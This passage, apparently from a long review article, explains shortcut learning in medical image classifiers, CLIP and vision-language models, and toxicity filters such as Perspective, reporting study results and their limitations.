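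Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had so large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top edge, where they usually appeared in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker or the patient's position can outweigh everything else in an X-ray, but not how often this happens.

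The networks could also learn real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. It altered the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, a change radiologists look for.

Some cues may still work at a new hospital. In both data sets, networks could recognize the patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. A detector that relied on either cue would keep some of its accuracy on the new data without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They measured the half of the performance that was lost, but they inferred their claim about the remaining half from what the networks could have used.

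Not every COVID-19 data set has the same flaws. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes programs that detect whether specific image features reveal the diagnosis. Sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This supports the view that careful collection helps, though a check for sharpness and contrast would not detect a marker that reveals the diagnosis.

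### Surgical ink in photographs of moles

The clearest evidence about a product on the market comes from dermatology. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a convolutional network that was approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions. The network estimates the probability that a lesion is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, a purple surgical ink, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

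| Photographs | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles wrongly flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Ink beside the lesion | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Because the lesions were the same each time, differences between patients cannot explain the result. The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The AUROC fell much less because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. Many moles crossed the threshold, but most melanomas still scored higher than most moles. A buyer who looked only at the AUROC could have missed the increase in false alarms.

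The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common in the training photographs of melanomas, which is plausible because surgeons mark lesions they plan to remove. The network also did better on cropped photographs than on uncropped ones without ink, so something else around the lesions may have misled it, or the closer view may have helped.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, ran a similar test on Moleanalyzer-pro, from the German company FotoFinder. They digitally added scale bars, the small rulers that appear in some photographs, to images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Without a scale bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as benign. With four of the six types of bar, that share fell to between 0% and 43.9%. The other two types did not significantly change it, and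 none of the six significantly changed the share of melanomas detected.

These failures depend on what appears in the photograph. In a separate comparison on 1,981 lesions photographed in ordinary practice, Moleanalyzer-pro correctly identified 95.3% of the benign ones. Its makers or users can avoid many of these failures by keeping ink and scale bars out of the images, as both studies recommend.

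### Why removing one cue may not be enough

Cropping worked for the moles because the ink lay outside the lesion. It would be less reliable for chest X-rays, where Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital in most parts of the image. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested networks on medical images with different parts covered. On chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence that networks could make predictions from parts irrelevant to the diagnosis. On photographs of the back of the eye, used to detect glaucoma, the scores revealed no shortcut, but attribution maps could not rule one out.

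In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They chose this task because knee X-rays should be useless for it. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUROC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The same kind of network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

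When the researchers tried to remove the influence of the clinic and the X-ray machine's manufacturer, the networks learned other patterns. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill says that if a model cannot learn one such element, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored". This fits how training works, because once the manufacturer is no longer informative, a weaker cue, such as the year, becomes the easiest way to reduce the remaining error.

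The knee experiment is limited as evidence about medical products. Drinking habits vary with age and sex, both of which can affect bones, so part of the signal may have come from the patients' bodies rather than the equipment. The researchers also note that the result for the year establishes only what a network can learn. Still, the experiment does establish that an above-chance score on medical images is weak evidence of a medical discovery.

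Developers can also train a network so that its internal features no longer reveal where an image came from. This cannot work for the COVID-19 data described above, because if every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a network that cannot identify the source has no way to identify the diagnosis.

Collecting better data is more promising. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. They built hundreds of models for their audit, and Janizek says that changing the network's design had little effect compared with changing the data. The pneumonia experiment also supports changing the data, because when both hospitals had the same rate of disease, the same-source score was almost identical to the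 score in Indiana. But equalizing the rates removes only the hospital as a cue, so a model can still rely on drains, portable machines or any other detail that accompanies the disease within each hospital.

Software can help developers find such details before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents a free tool that summarizes large collections of X-rays and picks out images for people to check. The paper also warns that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2026) instead uses a model that edits chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts in other models.

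### When a cue carries medical information

Some cues that look like shortcuts are medically relevant. Many diseases are more common in older people, and doctors take age into account. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave said that using a patient's age to judge the likelihood of COVID-19 is "not wrong per se". He objected that a doctor would expect the detector's result to come from signs of disease in the X-ray and would not know that it reflected the patient's age. A doctor who had already considered age and then treated the result as independent evidence would count age twice.

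Removing all information about age from a model could therefore make its diagnoses worse, but leaving it in could make the model less accurate for some age groups, for instance if it gives too little weight to early signs of a disease in young people. Showing that a network can recognize age does not settle which of these applies, because age affects how the lungs and bones look, and a good detector has to examine those anyway.

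Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, proposed a test for shortcut learning. Their network has a shared part, which turns an image into a set of internal features, and two outputs, one predicting the disease and the other the patient's age. Training the shared part to reduce errors in the age prediction adds information about age to the features, and reversing the direction of those updates removes it.

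The researchers use this control to train many versions of the network, with different amounts of age information, and measure two things in each version:

- how accurately age can be predicted from the internal features;
- how much the errors in diagnosing the disease differ between age groups.

If the differences in errors between age groups grow as the features contain more information about age, that is evidence that the model uses age as a shortcut and that this contributes to them. If the differences stay about the same, the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in a shortage of training images from one group or a disease that is harder to see in some patients, and removing the age information would not help. Brown and colleagues applied the test to X-rays and skin images and found some cases in which a shortcut did not explain the unequal errors.

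This test is more informative than checking whether a model can recognize age, because it varies the suspected cause and measures the effect. Researchers still have to suspect a particular cue and have labels for it. The versions of the model also have to diagnose the disease about equally well, since otherwise a change in the errors might only reflect a worse model. The test compares groups, so it would not reveal a shortcut that hurts every group equally.

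### What reached patients

Only the skin-lesion classifiers were approved products. The pneumonia, pneumothorax and knee models were research models, as were the COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues built for their audit. According to the Allen School, at least one of the published detectors they imitated, COVID-Net, was installed in several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of the published detectors was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

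None of the four main studies identifies a patient who was harmed, but they were not designed to find one. They tested models on collected images and did not follow patients whose treatment depended on the results. The likely harm from a skin classifier misled by ink is mostly needless worry and mole removal, whereas a pneumothorax detector that relied on drains could miss a life-threatening condition.

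Developers increasingly start with a large model trained on many images, and adapt it to several medical tasks. Some of these are language models that accept medical images. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that a shortcut in the original model can carry over to every model adapted from it, and that the risk grows as hospitals adopt such models. The warning is based on how developers reuse models, not on measurements of how often products in clinical use fail this way. A hospital could check a product it already uses by repeating the ink experiment with its own equipment. It would photograph the same lesions with and without the marks its staff normally make, and count how many diagnoses change.

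## Image models trained on web data that rely on backgrounds and written words

Each medical classifier learned from the images of a few hospitals or archives. Since 2021, many developers have trained image models on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where cows appear on grass, on beaches and in cartoons. That variety seemed likely to weaken the shortcuts researchers had already found in models trained on smaller collections.

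### A source tag, a blue border and a beach

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two research models, a neural network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognized horses well in held-out photographs. Attribution maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the older classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but barely changed the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

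The neural network had a different shortcut, which was to use the borders of pictures to recognize airplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so software filled in the borders of the others, and airplane photographs mostly got a plain blue border. The network's outputs changed strongly when the researchers filled in the borders differently. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they read the network's maps one at a time, and found it with a program that groups similar maps.

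*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gave the well-known example of cows on beaches. It shows results from a commercial service, Clarifai, for only three photographs. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another it gave "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs can't show how often the service failed, or whether the beach caused the failures rather than the animals' size or pose.

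Their main experiment was much larger, using 57,868 images from 20 camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, in the American Southwest. A network trained on images from ten of the locations misidentified 19.1% of animals photographed there on other days and 41.0% of those at new locations. The mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%. The rate at new locations was still more than twice as high, which suggests the scenery around the animal was only part of the problem. Lighting and camera angle also differed between locations.

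### How a model learns from captions

In 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that learns from web pictures paired with captions. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training makes each picture's list more similar to the list for its own caption and less similar to the lists for the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, a user writes captions such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and picks the one CLIP scores as most similar to the photograph. This is called zero-shot classification, because it needs no further training on the chosen labels.

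OpenAI reported that CLIP matched ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and did better than existing systems on difficult image collections that included sketches, cartoons and statues. Part of that advantage depends on how people use the model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which compared 89 models, found that CLIP's advantage shrank significantly after researchers trained a final layer for it on ImageNet's labels.

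CLIP's training does not distinguish an animal from its surroundings. If most pictures with "cow" in the caption show grass, associating the word with grass also reduces the error. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simplified model with two classes. Each picture has an intended signal with average strength 1 and standard deviation σ, and a background signal with average strength μ. The background agrees with the right answer in nearly all the training pairs. If μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2 and the background signal varies less than the intended one, the model does well when the background fits the answer and badly when it does not.

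With σ = 1, for example, the threshold is 1.5. If μ is 2 and the background signal has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formulas give an accuracy of at least 98% when the background fits and an error rate of at least 66% when it does not, apart from terms that vanish as the training set grows. The proof assumes linear networks and a simplified error measure, so these figures are not predictions for CLIP itself. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, or trained it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The pictures showed nine kinds of object, each with its own background color 80% of the time. When the colors changed, training on captions worked no meaningfully better than ordinary training on labels, even if the captions named the color.

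### Written words that override the object

Writing in a picture often names what the picture shows, as on a shop sign or a product box, so learning to read helps a model match pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some of CLIP's internal units responded to one idea in several forms, such as a photograph of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. When they laid the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

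Eight overlaid words may also hide part of the animal, so a note beside an object is a better test of the effect of text. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note in the picture labeling it as one. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog also made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. One unit in CLIP responded to both piggy banks and "$$$".

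The mistake is arguably due partly to how people turn CLIP, a caption-matching model, into a classifier. The word is in the picture, and a caption might quote it. If the user offers only "apple" and "iPod", neither choice describes an apple with a note on it. *From What to How* (2025) supports this argument, because it found that more descriptive captions made CLIP more robust, especially to writing. Still, anyone who uses CLIP with simple labels will get the wrong answer for this picture.

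The same study found over 220 failures of four kinds, including those caused by ambiguous labels such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual features but much less robust to writing and ambiguous labels. Learning from captions therefore seems to have weakened one kind of shortcut while creating another. Larger versions of CLIP did better on both ordinary and misleading pictures.

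OpenAI published two versions of CLIP with these findings, so outsiders could use a model with this flaw. The examples come from deliberate tests, and OpenAI does not report any harm to users.

### Animals on uncommon backgrounds

Early tests found that CLIP also relied on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) used pictures of birds pasted onto different scenes, and CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested whether CLIP could tell spiders from crabs. It correctly identified only about 42% of spiders on beaches, which is worse than guessing. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to the background. In one example, CLIP's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 30.8%, though part of the drop may be because noise makes a picture look unnatural.

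Wang and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal from natural photographs. They collected pictures of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, removed unclear ones, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a small version of CLIP on the pictures and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which CLIP was most accurate in an "easy" group and those with the background on which it was least accurate in a "hard" group. CounterAnimal has 45 animals, 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The small CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

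| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP used to choose the photographs | 400 million pairs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| Medium CLIP | 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| Large CLIP | 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Largest CLIP | 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| Large CLIP | 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
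| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger models had smaller drops, but more data made little difference. For the large CLIP, going from 400 million to 2 billion pairs reduced the drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Filtering the data for quality helped much more, even with half as many pairs. Adding data probably helped little because a bigger collection from the same web contains the same correlations. Wang and colleagues checked this with a tool for searching web training data. The easy background was more common than the hard one for 36 of the 44 animals they listed. For polar bears, they counted 17 on snow and one on grass. Many of the counts are very small, so they are only rough evidence.

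The researchers also concluded that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. That comparison is unfair to CLIP, because they chose the photographs by looking for backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. Even so, the best CLIP model in their full results, trained on a larger set of filtered data, dropped by only 6.6 points, less than any of the 15 ImageNet models. Averaging over 80 caption templates instead of using one also reduced the small CLIP model's drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

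Different models tend to fail on the same classes, so a benchmark built this way is useful for testing models other than the one used to select its pictures. *Spuriosity Rankings* measured how much accuracy on each class fell when the usual accompanying features were missing, and found an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, which means that two models share about half of the variation between classes.

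Backgrounds may not explain the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the gaps in CounterAnimal "cannot be attributed solely" to backgrounds. A bear on grass may be farther from the camera than a bear on snow, or harder to see, and sorting photographs by background does not remove such differences. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tries to separate the effects of object and background by placing 33 kinds of object on the same set of varied backgrounds, which comes closer to a counterfactual edit that changes only the background.

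Wang and colleagues also tested LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two early vision-language models, which accept pictures and answer in text. Both use CLIP-style image networks. With 20 possible labels, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 10.0 points from 40.1%, and MiniGPT-4's fell by 8.3 points from 48.0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's large CLIP fell by more, 14.3 points, but it started at 86.4%. As a share of each model's correct answers, the losses were 25% for LLaVA and 17% for both MiniGPT-4 and CLIP, so the smaller drops in points aren't evidence that the vision-language models relied less on backgrounds.

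The benchmark is still in use, including in *SwordBench* (2026). Researchers have also begun to look for the background shortcut inside the model. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) divided the last four layers of a large CLIP model into 4,096 components and used a language model to rate how closely each related to backgrounds or locations. It then removed the high-scoring components to try to make CLIP more robust on the pasted birds.

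### Models trained without labels

Some image models learn without labels or captions, for example to group similar pictures or flag unusual ones. These models can still learn shortcuts. Their training includes no right answers for a feature to correlate with, but developers later use them for tasks that do have right answers, and the features they learned to detect or ignore affect the results.

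*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used attribution maps to examine such models and found the effect "widespread". *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every anomaly detector it tested relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases. Each did so in its own way, and combining several detectors reduced the problem.

### The 124 patterns in SpuriVerse

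Vision-language models are now part of ordinary chat products, and people ask them about far more than animals. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in such models without deciding beforehand which features to suspect. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, taken from existing benchmarks, and narrowed them down in several steps:

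1. They kept the 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered wrongly.
2. They asked GPT-4o which errors came from a spurious correlation and which features were responsible. This left 1,717 questions.
3. Two members of the team reviewed the explanations and accepted 194.
4. For each of these, they generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same.
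5. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on both sets, and kept the question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one model by 30 points or more.

The remaining 124 questions became the benchmark's patterns. In one example, the image shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, and the umbrella can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy. In another, a model can mistake a person walking with ski poles for someone skiing.

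The generated pictures are the strongest part of this method, because GPT-4o's explanation of its own error might be wrong, especially since the prompt told it that the error was most likely due to a spurious correlation. The final test is not very strict, because with ten pictures in each set, a gap of 30 points is only three pictures. A model that was right 70% of the time on both kinds would show such a gap by chance about 11% of the time, and each question had three chances to pass, one per model. Since 64% of the questions passed, chance cannot explain most of them, but a few of the 124 may be flukes. Others are not clearly shortcuts. A model that mistakes a mannequin for a real person, for instance, may just not see the difference.

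Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models on the original photographs, the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and ordinary questions from the same sources. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
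| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original photographs. Hard questions alone would lower scores toward the guessing rate but not below it, so something in the photographs probably led different models to the same wrong answers.

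GPT-4o's own score of 15.3% means much less, because the researchers built the test from 124 questions that it had answered wrongly. The score represents 19 questions that it got right on a second attempt. On the generated pictures, it had the third-highest score of the 15 models, so it would rank last on the original photographs mainly because of how the questions were selected.

For the same reason, none of these scores measures how often the models fail in everyday use. The 124 patterns make up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors on the source benchmarks and 0.2% of all the questions. The true share of errors due to shortcuts could be higher, because the researchers discarded every case they could not confirm. People's own questions also differ from those in benchmarks. CounterAnimal has the same limitation. If, hypothetically, 5% of polar bear photographs showed grass and the rest showed snow,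 the small CLIP model would recognize 96.3% of the bears, only 1.3 points below its score on snow.

The newest models in the study came out in spring 2025, so the results do not show how well models released in 2026 would do.

### What warnings and fine-tuning changed

Asking a model to reason step by step helped only a little. Warning it about misleading features helped more. GPT-4o's score on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and a smaller Qwen model's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. GPT-4o's score on ordinary questions fell by about two points.

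Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B on some of the patterns and tested them on others, using five different splits with about 25 test patterns each.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen patterns | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen patterns | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
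| Original photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training only on ordinary questions changed the scores on unseen patterns much less, to 48.8% for Llama and 34.4% for Qwen, so practice with the format does not explain the gains. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring misleading features. They attribute the losses on ordinary questions to the models' dependence on shortcuts, which often give the right answer.

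A less favorable explanation is that the model may have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the most conspicuous feature suggested the wrong answer in every generated training picture. This rule would itself be a shortcut, learned from pictures in which an umbrella never appeared with rain. It would also work on unseen patterns, but would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data makes the rule less useful, which would explain why the mixture recovered some of the lost accuracy but reduced the gain. A test that paired each sunny picture containing an umbrella with a rainy one could distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had learned to look at the weather would get both right.

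## Toxicity filters and AI-writing detectors that judge by wording

Shortcuts also affect software that classifies text. A toxicity filter scores comments for abuse, and an AI-writing detector estimates whether a machine wrote a passage. The designers want to know how a comment treats people, or who wrote an essay, but training rewards relying on any wording that tends to accompany the right answer. Websites and universities use such software on people's writing, so its mistakes often harm the writer.

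The best-documented toxicity filter is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, reports that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. It also reports that the New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems.

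### How "gay" came to raise toxicity scores

Early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data. They studied a model trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, each of which human raters had labeled toxic or not.

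The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Of the held-out comments from the same source, 9.6% were toxic. At that rate, 100,000 comments would include 9,600 toxic ones. "Gay" would appear in 288 of those and in 500 comments overall, so about 58% of comments containing the word would be toxic, six times the usual rate. A model can reduce its training error by raising the toxicity score whenever the word appears, and the data had too few harmless uses of it to correct this.

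The model's AUROC was 0.960 on 31,866 held-out comments from the same source, so that test did not reveal the problem. To expose it, the researchers wrote sentence templates with a gap for an identity word. Some were harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and others toxic ("I hate all ___"). They filled the gaps with about 50 different words to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Sentences from the same template differ only in the identity word, so the test applies counterfactual edits on a large scale.

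They then added 4,620 harmless sentences from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen so that comments containing each of the worst-affected words would be toxic no more often than comments overall. They also matched the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen additions from Wikipedia articles.

| Training data | AUROC, ordinary comments | AUROC, template sentences | Spread of false-positive rates |
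|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 |
| With random additions | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 |
| With chosen additions | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 |

The last column adds up how far each identity word's false-positive rate lies from the overall rate, so it would be zero if the model treated all the words alike. The chosen sentences reduced this total by 29% with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. The random sentences did not reduce it, so the improvement came from the choice of sentences, not the amount of data.

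These figures describe a research model. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) examined the service itself, comparing the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, for which Jigsaw had used bias-reduction techniques. The newer version was less likely to score harmless sentences with identity words as toxic, but it still sometimes did. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gave another example, in which toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless.

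Template sentences are much simpler than real comments, and *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) argues against relying on measurements made with them, including those from Jigsaw's set. These measurements are still good evidence that a word can change a score, but weaker evidence of how often this happens on a website.

### Dialect and the people who label tweets

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar error that did not depend on identity words. They examined two collections of tweets (about 25,000 and about 100,000) that crowd workers had labeled for abuse. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Workers had more often labeled tweets offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the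 first collection) or abusive (0.35 in the second) when the tweets were more likely to be in the dialect.

Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same association. Among tweets that the workers had not called offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. The second classifier wrongly called 26.0% of the tweets in African American English abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in English typical of white users.

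The 46.3% comes from the first collection, which was gathered by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. Since 77% of its tweets were labeled "offensive", the figure is not a rate for everyday tweets. But on a large collection gathered without such a search, both classifiers also rated tweets in the dialect as offensive or abusive more than twice as often as those in white-aligned English. Treating that gap as an error requires assuming that neither dialect is more toxic on average, an assumption Sap and colleagues state openly.

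They also tried Perspective in December 2018. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the second phrase as harmless. Across 100,000 random tweets, however, the correlation between the dialect and Perspective's score was only 0.056, so dialect accounted for well under 1% of the variation in scores. Most tweets probably contain no such phrase, so severe errors on some sentences can have little effect on the overall correlation.

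The problem with "gay" arose because the data had too few harmless examples, though its labels were mostly right. Here the labels themselves were doubtful, because workers judged the tweets without knowing who was speaking. Sap and colleagues tested this by having new workers rate 1,351 tweets. When workers saw only the text, 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English were "yes", the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when workers also saw the estimated dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions added that the author was probably Black. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers note that some may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, if some labels are wrong, a held-out test that uses the same labels will count some of the classifier's errors as correct, and collecting more tweets labeled in the same way will not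 help.

### The end of Perspective and the move to language models

Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service. Jigsaw accepted requests for access only until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen.

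The published error rates may not describe the current service, because Jigsaw kept retraining the model without publishing a log of the changes or letting users stay on an earlier version. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. But Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged content by or about gay and transgender people, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and African American English. Other studies found inconsistent scores across languages. In one, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Jigsaw did not publish who labeled the training comments or what instructions they had, so outsiders can't explain the differences they measure.

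Some websites are replacing Perspective with large language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support site of the forum software Discourse, one contributor wrote that customers already used a language-model feature that each community could adapt and that could do everything Perspective did.

Much less is known about whom the alternatives to Perspective wrongly flag. Hartmann and colleagues write that no comparable body of evidence exists for Perspective's closed competitors, and that Perspective's faults are so well documented partly because Jigsaw published its own tests. They review the main alternatives as of 2026 but give no error rates for any group. OpenAI can change the model behind a fixed name in its moderation service, which would make results hard to compare over time, as happened with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download,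 accept a written policy along with the comment. A website could write a policy that permits reclaimed slurs, but the model might still flag a comment because of the word. Testing the model on template sentences would be an easy way to check.

### UNMASK, a program that looks for cues

Jigsaw's researchers chose their identity words by hand, so their test could find only the shortcuts they already suspected. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search:

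1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns yes or no for any text.
2. A program runs the code on the training data and keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The program checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
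4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the label drops, the program concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

The third and fourth steps are necessary because a classifier may not rely on a pattern in its training data. In an experiment on pairs of sentences, one pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold, but neither of the two models tested used it.

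For toxicity, the researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older and fairly small language models, on about 269,000 public comments. UNMASK found ten patterns. Six involved identity words and together covered six of the eight identities that people had labeled in the data, although the program had no access to those labels. The other four included derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you". Both models relied on all ten patterns, at least when the edits removed several at once.

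RoBERTa usually outperforms BERT because of its more extensive training, but it did worse here. The researchers measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each identity, and the lowest figure was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa. Retraining only the last layer on data balanced by the discovered patterns raised these figures to 71.8% and 72.1%, while BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using hand-labeled groups.

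Reducing false alarms can mean missing more abuse. Using another repair method, the researchers compared UNMASK's patterns with a list of single words, all of which turned out to be insults. For comments about each of the eight identities, UNMASK's patterns led to fewer errors on harmless comments but more errors on toxic ones. People in those groups would have found it easier to post about themselves, but would have seen more abuse directed at them.

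When an edit removes several patterns at once, the measured effect is only an upper bound on each pattern's effect. UNMASK also finds only shortcuts that a simple line of code can express, so it misses those based on topic or on writing style, which AI-writing detectors depend on heavily.

### Why predictable prose looks machine-made

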